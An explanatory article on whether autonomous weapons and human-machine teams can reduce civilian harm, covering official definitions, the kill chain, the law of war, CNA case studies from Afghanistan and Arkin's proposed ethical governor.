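# Can autonomous weapons protect civilians? The case for human-machine teams and the pressure to remove the human

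## What are autonomous weapons and human-machine teams?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades. In a human-machine team, people and machines share the tasks of one decision or operation. For example, an intelligence analyst might work with software that marks vehicles in drone footage, or a sailor might supervise an automatic gun.

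Some governments, soldiers and scholars argue that machines do certain targeting tasks better than people, and that handing over those tasks could reduce civilian deaths. They add that humans would keep control of the use of force. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre, for example, argues for combining people and machines rather than choosing between them. People make the same claim for software that only proposes targets, so it matters which kind of system a speaker means.

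### What counts as autonomous

Most discussions start from an American definition. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Engaging a target means attacking it, and the directive's glossary defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Neither word implies that the machine understands anything, or even that it contains artificial intelligence (AI). The US Congressional Research Service points out that the American categories depend mainly on the human operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication.

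The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. Outlook India reports that it covers weapons that, once a person has activated them, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The sensors register features such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares these with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing to attack.

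The two definitions differ more in scope than in wording. The ICRC refers to a human and the Pentagon to an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's directive had dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. A landmine fits both definitions fairly well, since the victim's footstep completes the "selection", but the directive excludes mines and cyber weapons from its rules.

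The Pentagon also has a category that the short ICRC definition lacks, semi-autonomous weapons. These attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that nothing else will be in the seeker's view. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a difficult example, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

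In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the definition that the Pentagon and the ICRC share the "standard view" and argue that it is too broad. It covers both missile interceptors and landmines, so nobody could sensibly say that autonomous weapons as a class either protect or endanger civilians.

Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis said it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition seems designed to produce that political answer. Britain has since made its definition less strict.

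According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines *lethal* autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that hosts the talks. Lundgren and Wood report that the definition largely follows the American one but adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. They doubt that this addition narrows the definition much, since debris from an intercepted drone can also kill people when it lands on houses. An earlier draft by the treaty's group of experts, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets, for example by telling a munition to attack radars of a certain type without choosing a particular radar.

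None of this wording is final. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that in November states gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord.

### One attack from start to finish

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Armed forces divide it differently, but the work is much the same. Suppose an army believes that its enemy is moving artillery shells by truck through farmland.

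1. Find. Drones and satellites collect images of the district. Software can scan all of them for vehicles, while an analyst can watch a few screens, or read a report from a villager that no sensor would pick up.
2. Identify. Software compares one truck with the examples in its training data and attaches a label. A person can do the same by eye, and can also ask whether it is harvest time and whose barn the truck just left.
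3. Track. The truck drives on, under trees and past other trucks. Software can follow it from frame to frame, and so can a person whose attention holds.
4. Select. A commander settles that this truck will be attacked, perhaps after a program has ranked it above the others. In an autonomous weapon, a match between the sensor data and the target profile settles it.
5. Choose the means and the moment. Planning software can suggest a munition. A commander can decide to wait until the truck has left the village.
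6. Engage. An operator steers the munition by video, or the munition homes in by itself. If the radio link holds and the design allows it, a person can still call the attack off.
7. Assess. Software can compare images from before and after to establish that the truck is gone. Finding out who was in the farmhouse next to it usually takes people who ask.

The Pentagon's directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to select. The weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in.

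An autonomous weapon changes the order of events as well as the division of labour between people and machines. An army ordinarily identifies a target before launching a weapon at it, but it can launch an autonomous weapon first, and the person who orders the launch may not know which object the weapon will hit, or when.

### Piloted drones, decision support and autonomous weapons

A person controls a remotely piloted weapon from another location. The American company AeroVironment makes the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can wait in the air over an area and then destroys itself along with its target. Just Security describes earlier versions as largely piloted by people, who had to give up control only for the final dive. Those versions also had automated guidance that could keep pursuing the target if the control link dropped, but only after a person had selected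 it.

A decision-support system analyses data or proposes targets, but it fires nothing itself and leaves the decision to attack to a person. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such software to the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees; newer versions learn patterns from large amounts of data. Their example, MetaConstellation from the American software company Palantir, merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Image-recognition models detect and track vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for clues about an enemy's location or intent. Palantir claims that MetaConstellation can also answer questions in plain English and alert users when conditions they have set are met. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

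Autonomous weapons have also existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It looks for radar signals, which are far easier to recognise than a truck full of shells. Defensive guns have a similarly narrow task. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that has protected warships since the 1980s, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles automatically. The directive's category for this kind of work covers operator-supervised weapons that stop attacks too fast or too numerous for manual defence by targeting equipment rather than people.

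More recent cases are harder to classify, partly because outsiders have to infer what the software did. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without a radio link. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that human operators directed the drone to the station and that onboard software then picked the specific object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. This account rests on Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Even if every detail is right, the case is hard to fit to the definitions, because a person chose the place and a machine chose the aim point, and either could count as "selecting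 the target".

Teams can form around any of these systems. Ukraine's defence ministry has described an interceptor drone whose operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the interceptor to engage it. The interceptor then guides itself to the target. An analyst and a commander using MetaConstellation form a different sort of team, in which the machine does its work before the human decides.

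### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe these weapons by the human's place in the decision loop. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack, a human *on* the loop can only stop one, and a human *out of* the loop can do neither. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous ones, and the Congressional Research Service equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy. These terms are not agreed legal categories, and they match the official definitions only loosely. Under the American definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if someone watches it the whole time.

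Officials use the labels loosely too. According to a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had already pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase did not appear in the 2012 version of the policy. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no agreed definition. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reporters describe in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, uses "human in the loop" for systems in which a human *initiates* actions, which is different from approving them. It contrasts these with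 future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

More seriously, the labels describe a person's place in or out of the loop but omit what the person knows, how long they have to decide, and whether they could realistically refuse. Suppose an officer in the loop has fifteen seconds to approve a strike on a marked building and cannot see the footage behind the recommendation. A second officer spends a day studying a stretch of coast, confirms that civilian ships (which also carry radar) have left, and then launches a radar-hunting munition that he cannot recall. The second officer is out of the loop but has exercised far more judgment than the first. But he assessed an area and a type of target some time before the strike, and a civilian ship may have returned in the meantime.

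Being on the loop can also mean different degrees of control. The directive requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, but a sailor has little time to intervene when a missile is seconds away.

The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security reports that they can carry out an entire mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Whoever sets the operating procedure decides which description is true. Türkiye kept similar flexibility when it joined the September 2026 consensus. A United Nations transcript records its understanding that the text's references to control do not require constant direct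 human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs the conduct of armed conflict and applies to an attack whatever the weapon. Three of its duties come up often in arguments about autonomy, and the truck from the invented case can illustrate them.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. An army may attack a truck carrying shells to the front, but not the same model of truck carrying a farmer's grain to a mill.

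Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. If the ammunition truck stops beside a crowded market, destroying one load of shells would hardly justify killing twenty shoppers. The law has no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military gain, and whether an attack is proportionate depends on the harm that was foreseeable beforehand rather than on the final death count.

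Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. A commander might have a second analyst check the identification, use a smaller warhead, or wait ten minutes until the targeted truck is on an empty road. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a planner with a day to spare must do more than a crew under fire.

All three judgments depend on facts that can change between the decision and the impact. With a piloted drone, somebody may be watching when those facts change. When a weapon selects its own target, the person responsible has to make the judgments at launch, about a truck that nobody has seen yet. The truck the weapon finds may be the farmer's, or civilians may have walked into the area by then.

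## How do attacks come to kill civilians, and what could a machine prevent?

Whether software can protect civilians depends on what goes wrong in the attacks that kill them. Analysts at CNA, a non-profit American research organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses for the US Navy, studied more than 2,000 incidents from about 20 years of military operations and identified 12 ways that attacks harm civilians. They claim that AI could at least partly mitigate all 12.

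### What went wrong in 2,000 incidents

CNA's research on civilian harm grew out of its work on friendly fire. It was reconstructing American friendly-fire cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and one of those attacks had also hit civilians. The pilot had linked information about a threat to the wrong place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes how CNA then applied the same method to civilian harm in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, piecing incidents together from military records and, where available, press and civil-society accounts.

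They divide accidental harm into misidentification and collateral damage. Misidentification is an attack on civilians mistaken for a military target, while collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack aimed at a military target. Misidentification takes two forms. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat. In the truck example, a soldier might mistake the farmer's sacks of grain for crates of shells. In a misassociation, someone attaches information about a real target to the wrong people. A drone crew might track the ammunition truck until it goes under some trees, then mistakenly follow the farmer's truck when it comes out.

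CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), a summary of the same research, groups collateral damage into three types. In the first, the attackers expect the harm and accept it as proportionate. In the second, they don't know that civilians are present, because the civilians were indoors when an analyst estimated the likely damage, arrived after the estimate, or walked into the target area at the last moment. In the third, the weapon does something unexpected, such as missing, damaging the house next door, or setting off a second explosion that reaches further than the weapon's own blast. In the cases CNA reviewed, the two unexpected types together were more common than the first.

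CNA (2018) found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. The forces had assumed that the civilians they killed had been near a real target. A more precise bomb or a smaller warhead can spare people near a real target, but it does little for a family whom the attacker has mistaken for fighters.

Most incidents also had more than one cause. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) describes four recurring failures: poor communication, poor knowledge of where civilians are and what they do, false assumptions, and failure to consider safer options. Often somebody knew a fact that would have stopped the attack but did not pass it on. If an attack requires several failures to coincide, correcting one may prevent it. This is the best reason to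 think that a fairly simple warning system could help.

Lewis and colleagues state some of the data's limits. The cases come mainly from campaigns against insurgents and terrorists, who wore no uniforms and hid among civilians. In a war between large armies, commanders would more often knowingly accept some civilian deaths to hit an important target, so the "about half" figure may not apply.

The records also depend on what armed forces noticed. Lewis and colleagues report that the Pentagon's assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm, and that officers in the campaign against the Islamic State insisted they always knew when it occurred. Misidentification may be especially easy to miss, since the attackers believe the dead were fighters. The US military at first assessed its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul as a success, although it had killed ten civilians. If many such cases never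 reached the records, CNA's figure for misidentification is too low.

A collection of harmful attacks also cannot show how often soldiers judged equally ambiguous scenes correctly. Anyone designing a warning system would need to know this, because a program that flagged every ambiguous scene would raise many false alarms.

### Kunar, 2011

On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. CNA reports that the soldiers had been attacked every day for a week and expected another attack that day. They had previously taken fire from a position near the ridge. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander judged the group an imminent threat and approved an attack in self-defence.

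An hour later the district police told the unit that it had killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged between 6 and 17. The soldiers had counted only four people. The girls had been gathering grass for their animals, cutting it with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

Lewis and colleagues describe a similar case without naming the place or date. A commander reasoned that no good people would be on a nearby mountain, and the attack killed five teenage girls who were collecting hay. If this is the same incident, CNA's publications give different numbers of girls killed.

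The soldiers in Kunar saw bare heads, a metal object and figures bent over the ground, and misread them. Little information was lost between people. CNA's example of how AI might have helped is the Kabul strike, so applying its ideas to Kunar is an inference. An image-recognition program might have labelled the object a sickle, if the camera could resolve it at that distance. It might also have flagged that one of the figures the soldiers took for men was the size of a six-year-old.

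But a program could have made the same mistake as the soldiers. Uncovered heads and a long metal object might well appear in a crude profile of an Afghan fighter. The most useful fact was probably that local people cut grass on that ridge, which no single image could show. To learn this, someone would have had to ask a villager or record what normally happened there over several weeks.

Time mattered too. In another Afghan case that Lewis and Ilachinski recount, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected them of planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the two were children. The soldiers in Kunar believed they could not wait. Software might have prompted them to look again, but a commander who was expecting an attack that day would still have had to agree.

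### Uruzgan, 2010

Early on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and Afghan troops flew into western Uruzgan province for a search operation after daybreak. A Predator drone and an AC-130, a large aircraft armed with guns, supported them. According to Lewis and colleagues, the team was looking for a man responsible for a bomb-making network.

While the team waited, it received an intercepted message in which somebody told fighters to gather, hide their weapons and wait for the aircraft to leave. The interception gave no direction, so the speaker's location was unknown. The Predator crew then saw vehicles driving south towards the team and decided that they were probably carrying the fighters.

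The Predator crew watched two SUVs, later joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and drove away until they were about 12 kilometres from the American team. Imagery analysts watching the video from another location described the scene in less aggressive terms than the crew did, and reported that children were present. But they had no direct link to the troops on the ground and could only send their observations to the crew.

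The crew did not pass on the report of children and described the convoy as "flanking" the American position. The ground commander believed the vehicles were close and about to attack, and called in helicopters. The helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individuals. The pilots stopped when they noticed people running away in the kind of brightly coloured clothes Afghan women wear.

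American investigators counted 23 dead and 12 wounded, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Predator drone crew criticized*, while Lewis and colleagues give 27 dead. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the official investigation's finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force. DVIDS, the US military's media service, also reports that higher command posts did not analyse the situation properly or send the commander the evidence that the vehicles were harmless.

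Supplying some of the missing information would hardly have required AI. A shared map showing both positions would have let the commander see that the convoy was moving away. Lewis and colleagues add that the few roads through those mountains gave the vehicles no way to circle back, and an ordinary route-planning program could have shown this. A program that compared the intercept with the video might have flagged that nothing tied the message to these vehicles.

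It is harder to argue that better recognition of the children would have prevented the attack, because the analysts had already recognised them. A program that labelled them "child" on the video would have helped only if the ground commander had received the label, or if the drone crew had taken it more seriously than they took the analysts. Good cameras did not solve the problem either. CNA found that drones in Afghanistan had a higher rate of civilian casualty incidents than crewed aircraft.

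### What Afghanistan changed from 2009

Commanders in Afghanistan had been issuing orders to reduce civilian casualties for several years, with little success. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute this to the assumption that civilians usually died near a real target. In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American count. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, then made protecting the population a priority, and CNA analysts began to study incidents while the fighting continued.

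Their findings led to fairly specific changes. Under a directive of July 2009, leaders were to limit air strikes on residential compounds. The analysts then noticed that forces took more care with buildings but still struck gatherings of people in the open, so later guidance covered those as well. They also found that some strikes began in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed. Under new guidance, forces were to deal with the immediate threat and seek approval before going further.

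Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops under fire could rely on them instead of calling for a bomb. Intelligence units watched areas beforehand to learn what normal life there looked like. By 2011 a directive instructed troops to assume that civilians were present unless they could establish otherwise.

Many of these changes moved judgement earlier, when people had more time and information. A soldier who knows that villagers dig ditches at dawn is less likely to mistake a man with a shovel for a bomber. CNA says civilian protection improved largely because people had to make fewer decisions under pressure, and cites this improvement to argue for human control across the whole targeting process.

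Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and kept falling. The risk per operation also fell where they could measure it. CNA found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in casualties among the international troops. When the figures for several kinds of operation worsened in January 2011, analysts alerted headquarters, commanders adjusted their practices, and the numbers came down again. Neither the earlier reductions nor this later one required an autonomous weapon.

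However, these are before-and-after comparisons, and the war also changed over those years. CNA also helped to develop the reforms whose success it reports. The Uruzgan and Kunar attacks both happened after the 2009 directive. In Uruzgan, the ground commander let the situation develop for hours, as the reformers wanted, but he still did not get the right information.

The habit of learning from incidents did not last either. Lewis and colleagues report that staff in the campaign against the Islamic State recorded civilian harm without analysing how to prevent it, and that the rate of harm rose year after year. CNA, however, cited the early part of that campaign in 2018 as evidence that American forces had applied the lessons of Afghanistan.

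### What software could flag

Lewis and Ilachinski compare nine ways of reducing civilian harm with 33 kinds of AI application. The table pairs the main functions they propose with the causes of harm, and the last column adds what each function would need in practice.

| How the harm happens | Proposed function | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians look or behave like fighters | Build a picture of normal civilian life and pause an attack that conflicts with it | Earlier observation of the area, including schools, aid offices and farms |
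| Someone attaches information about a real target to civilians | Warn that the vehicle or person on screen is not the original one | Tracking good enough to notice the switch |
| Civilians are present but the damage estimate missed them, or they arrived later | Compare the images behind the estimate with new ones | A visible change, such as an extra car outside |
| Civilians enter the target area at the last moment | Detect them and alert the operator | Time to cancel the attack or divert the weapon |
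| The attackers do not recognise a hospital or aid site | Detect protective symbols such as the red cross | A symbol that the sensor can see |
| The weapon affects more than the intended target | Improve damage estimates and the choice of weapon | Records of what earlier strikes actually did |

Lewis and Ilachinski call people entering the target area one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire and so lose sight of the surroundings. In Afghanistan, some crews switched back to a wider view before deciding to strike. Software could watch the wider view continuously while the operator concentrated on the target, and warn the operator if anyone entered the area.

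A warning after the weapon is in the air is useful only if someone can still act on it. American crews developed a tactic called Shift Cold, in which they chose an empty place beforehand and steered the bomb there if civilians appeared. Lewis and colleagues report that this worked only with laser-guided bombs. A GPS-guided bomb with a second, safer aim point was feasible, but the Pentagon did not seek to buy one.

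Comparing old and new images has a different weakness. If the original estimate missed people who were already inside, the comparison may miss them too. A second car outside a house suggests that somebody has arrived, but a family that has stayed indoors for days leaves no such clue. Lewis and colleagues note that women and children were particularly likely to remain inside and unseen.

The attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 shows how symbol recognition might work. Ground troops gave an AC-130 crew the coordinates of a prison under siege and said that the building was T-shaped. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew chose a T-shaped building about 400 metres away, which was the hospital. The attack lasted over an hour and killed 42 civilians. The hospital had the organisation's flags on its roof and a logo visible from the air, which a program might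 have recognised. But many military sensors work in infrared, where coloured symbols are hard to see.

A simpler check, comparing the target with a no-strike list, might have caught the error. The hospital had sent its coordinates to American and Afghan forces three days earlier, and American headquarters had them on such a list, but neither the aircraft nor the troops on the ground had access to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that makes operators search these lists for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. That account comes from a Palantir engineer, not an independent test. The tool would also depend on the lists being complete and available to the right people.

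CNA's own example, the Kabul strike, has the same problem. American analysts suspected that a car carried explosives for an attack on the airport, but the driver was an aid worker. That day he had stopped at the premises of his employer, which the US government funded. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software with better information about civilian life could have cast doubt on the identification, and that an alert about people near the car could have prompted another look. But the US Agency for International Development already knew what those premises were, and nobody had made that information available to the people planning the strike. Relatives were also moving towards the car as the missile hit, so an alert then would probably have come too late to cancel the launch.

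Some misidentifications call for a different remedy. At checkpoints, troops often fired on drivers who seemed to ignore a warning. Some troops warned drivers with green lasers, and some drivers took green to mean "go", drove forward and were shot. Lewis and colleagues report that Air Force guards used paintball guns instead, which consistently stopped cars and killed nobody. A program that recognised cars perfectly would have done little for a driver who misunderstood the signal.

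CNA's claim that AI could help with all 12 pathways is plausible, but it comes from matching causes with technologies rather than from measuring lives saved. Symbol recognition has some practical support, since the Australian armed forces have shown its usefulness in field experiments. Decision-support software could perform the functions in the table without an autonomous weapon. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed force seeking to field equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

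### Attacks on civilians by choice

CNA's classification of causes covers accidents. It leaves out attackers who know that their victims are civilians.

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and the war crime of attacking civilians, through drone attacks along the Dnipro River (UN Geneva, 2025). The attacks began in July 2024 and struck Kherson city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of the river. JURIST's *UN investigators* puts the death toll at roughly 150 over the previous year.

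In October 2025, the commission extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres of the right bank, in the Dnipropetrovsk, Kherson and Mykolaiv regions, where UN News (2025) describes a wide range of civilian targets. The figure of 150 deaths therefore covers only part of this area. According to the United Nations' *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025), the Russian authorities coordinated the short-range drone attacks to drive people out of their homes. The commission added forcible transfer of the population to its finding of crimes against humanity.

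Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones hunted Ukrainian civilians with cameras, then struck* describes drones that followed people by camera before attacking them. The commission found that the Russian authorities organised these attacks. Russia denies that it intentionally targets civilians and does not recognise the commission. If the commission is right, the operators did not need a program to tell them that the person on the screen was a civilian, and better recognition could even help such an attacker find more victims. An army could build a drone that does not strike anyone it identifies as a civilian, but authorities that organise attacks on civilians would have little reason to want that restriction.

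## What is the argument that autonomy can protect civilians?

The argument for autonomy concerns armed forces that intend to follow the law but whose soldiers sometimes fail to. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out an early version in his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He was convinced that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers can, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly.

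Arkin does not number his steps, but the argument needs roughly these:

1. Soldiers harm civilians partly because they are afraid, angry or in a hurry.
2. Engineers can build a weapon that has no such feelings and that a commander can afford to lose.
3. The weapon can establish the facts that matter under the law at least as reliably as the soldiers it replaces.
4. Engineers can write the law's limits into software, so that the weapon fires only within them.
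5. Armed forces will use the weapon in place of soldiers who would have done worse, and not to carry out extra attacks.

If all five hold, fewer civilians will die. Arkin spends most of the article on the failings of soldiers. He acknowledges that no software could yet reliably tell fighters from civilians, and lists this among the "daunting problems" that remain. He hardly discusses whether armies would use the weapons as substitutes or attack more often.

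### Fear, anger and a survey from Iraq

Arkin's best reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who waits to make sure that someone has a rifle may be killed first. A commander can order a robot to wait, move closer, or let the other side shoot first.

Arkin also expects robots to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Researchers think it contributed to the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The drone crew at Uruzgan may have made the same mistake. Arkin adds that robots could carry better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and combine information from many sources faster than a person. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report crimes, and its presence might discourage them.

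However, drones have long kept the person who shoots out of danger, and in CNA's Afghan data they still had a worse record on civilian casualties than crewed aircraft. Nobody was firing at the Predator crew at Uruzgan, but the crew was trying to protect soldiers on the ground who could still be killed. In Kunar, too, a robot on the ridge that could hold its fire would have helped the girls only if the men at the observation post had felt able to wait.

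To show that soldiers fall short, Arkin relied heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Army Surgeon General's office reported in November 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* gives the number of soldiers as 1,320; the survey also covered Marines. About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

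The survey also supports Arkin's point about emotion. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as calmer ones, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations.

These numbers are bad, but they are weak evidence about killing. The 10 per cent includes troops who only damaged property, and many of the other questions were about attitudes. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, earlier surveys in the series had not covered battlefield ethics, so there were no earlier results to compare. Soldiers may also have under-reported what they did. More importantly, CNA found that many of the soldiers who killed civilians in Afghanistan believed they were shooting at fighters, so a machine without anger would have done better in those cases only if it had also identified people more accurately.

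Arkin borrows a list of reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, recklessness, genocide and the punishment of whole populations, and remarks that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is reassuring in the case of revenge, which a soldier may take against orders. But genocide is usually a policy, and a machine would carry out the policy of whoever configured it, while soldiers sometimes disobey.

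### The ethical governor, step by step

To show how software could hold a weapon to the law, Arkin's laboratory built a prototype called an ethical governor. They took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that performs them. The laboratory demonstrated it in simulation, on a drone with a chain gun, missiles and 500-pound bombs. It works like this:

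1. Authorisation. The process runs only while the drone has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. Proposal. The drone's control software proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy. In the demonstrations it proposed to attack every enemy target it recognised, so that the governor would have something to block.
3. Evidence. Recognition software gives the target a label, such as "combatant", and a certainty score. The governor adds maps and mission data and produces simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital. If the score is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the drone may not attack, although it can manoeuvre for a better look.
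4. Prohibitions. The governor compares these statements with a list of forbidden attacks. Prohibitions from the law of war apply to every mission, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Others come from the orders for the day. A single match blocks the attack.
5. Obligations. Passing the prohibitions is not enough. At least one rule must also require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
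6. Proportionality. The governor takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release position with the least expected harm. It compares that harm with a limit that rises with the target's importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If no position is acceptable, it tries a less effective weapon.
7. Release or veto. If any check fails, a gate blocks the command. The drone resumes its mission, and the operator receives the rule that stopped the attack.

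Let *c* be the certainty score, *τ* the threshold, *H* the expected harm and *L(m)* the limit on that harm for a target of importance *m*. The governor releases the weapon only if *c* ≥ *τ*, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and *H* ≤ *L(m)*.

In one simulation, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral inside a zone where the drone had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

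The taxi example shows how much depends on how engineers set up the search. The simulation rated the bomb 90 per cent effective against a small convoy, with a civilian damage radius of 2,000 feet. For a Hellfire missile, the figures were 20 per cent and 20 feet. The missile might well have spared the taxi, but the search stops as soon as a more effective weapon passes. The governor also considered only different weapons and positions, not different times. A commander who takes precautions seriously would at least ask whether the attack could wait until the convoy had moved on.

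The developers invented the harm limits for the demonstration. On their scale, a target of importance 5 justifies even "high" collateral damage. Before the governor runs, someone has to decide whether a convoy rates a 2 or a 5, and in doing so makes much of the proportionality judgment.

The evidence step is the weakest part, and the developers acknowledge that they assume accurate recognition. If the drone had flown over Kunar and its software had labelled the girls "combatant" with a score above the threshold, the governor would have found no matching prohibition, applied an order to engage groups of fighters, and released the weapon. A rule against attacking hospitals also cannot protect a building that the software has mistaken for a prison, as the aircrew did at Kunduz.

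The governor could also work without an autonomous weapon, because an army could put the same checks between a human pilot's trigger and the missile. Blocking an attack and choosing a target carry different risks. If a governor wrongly blocks a pilot's shot, the army loses a target, which may put its own soldiers at risk, whereas a farmer dies if an autonomous weapon wrongly labels him a fighter. Most of what Arkin says about patience and restraint supports machines that can stop an attack, but it supports machines that select targets only if they can tell civilians from fighters well enough.

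### The five routes in the American paper

Governments have made a broader case. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the CCW talks, lists five ways that technology related to autonomous weapons could reduce risks to civilians. The last column of the table shows how each example compares with the definitions of autonomy that most states use.

| Route | Example | Does it need an autonomous weapon? |
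|---|---|---|
| Weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves | Anti-aircraft shells that break up if they miss, instead of falling on people | No |
| Better awareness of civilians | Software that picks out objects in hours of drone video for analysts | No, decision support is enough |
| Better estimates of an attack's effects | Planning software that estimates collateral damage in minutes instead of hours or days | No, decision support is enough |
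| Automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement | A bomb that releases smaller munitions, which detect and attack individual tanks | Sometimes |
| Fewer shots in self-defence | Microphones that locate a gunman in under a second, or guns that shoot down incoming rockets | Only for the guns |

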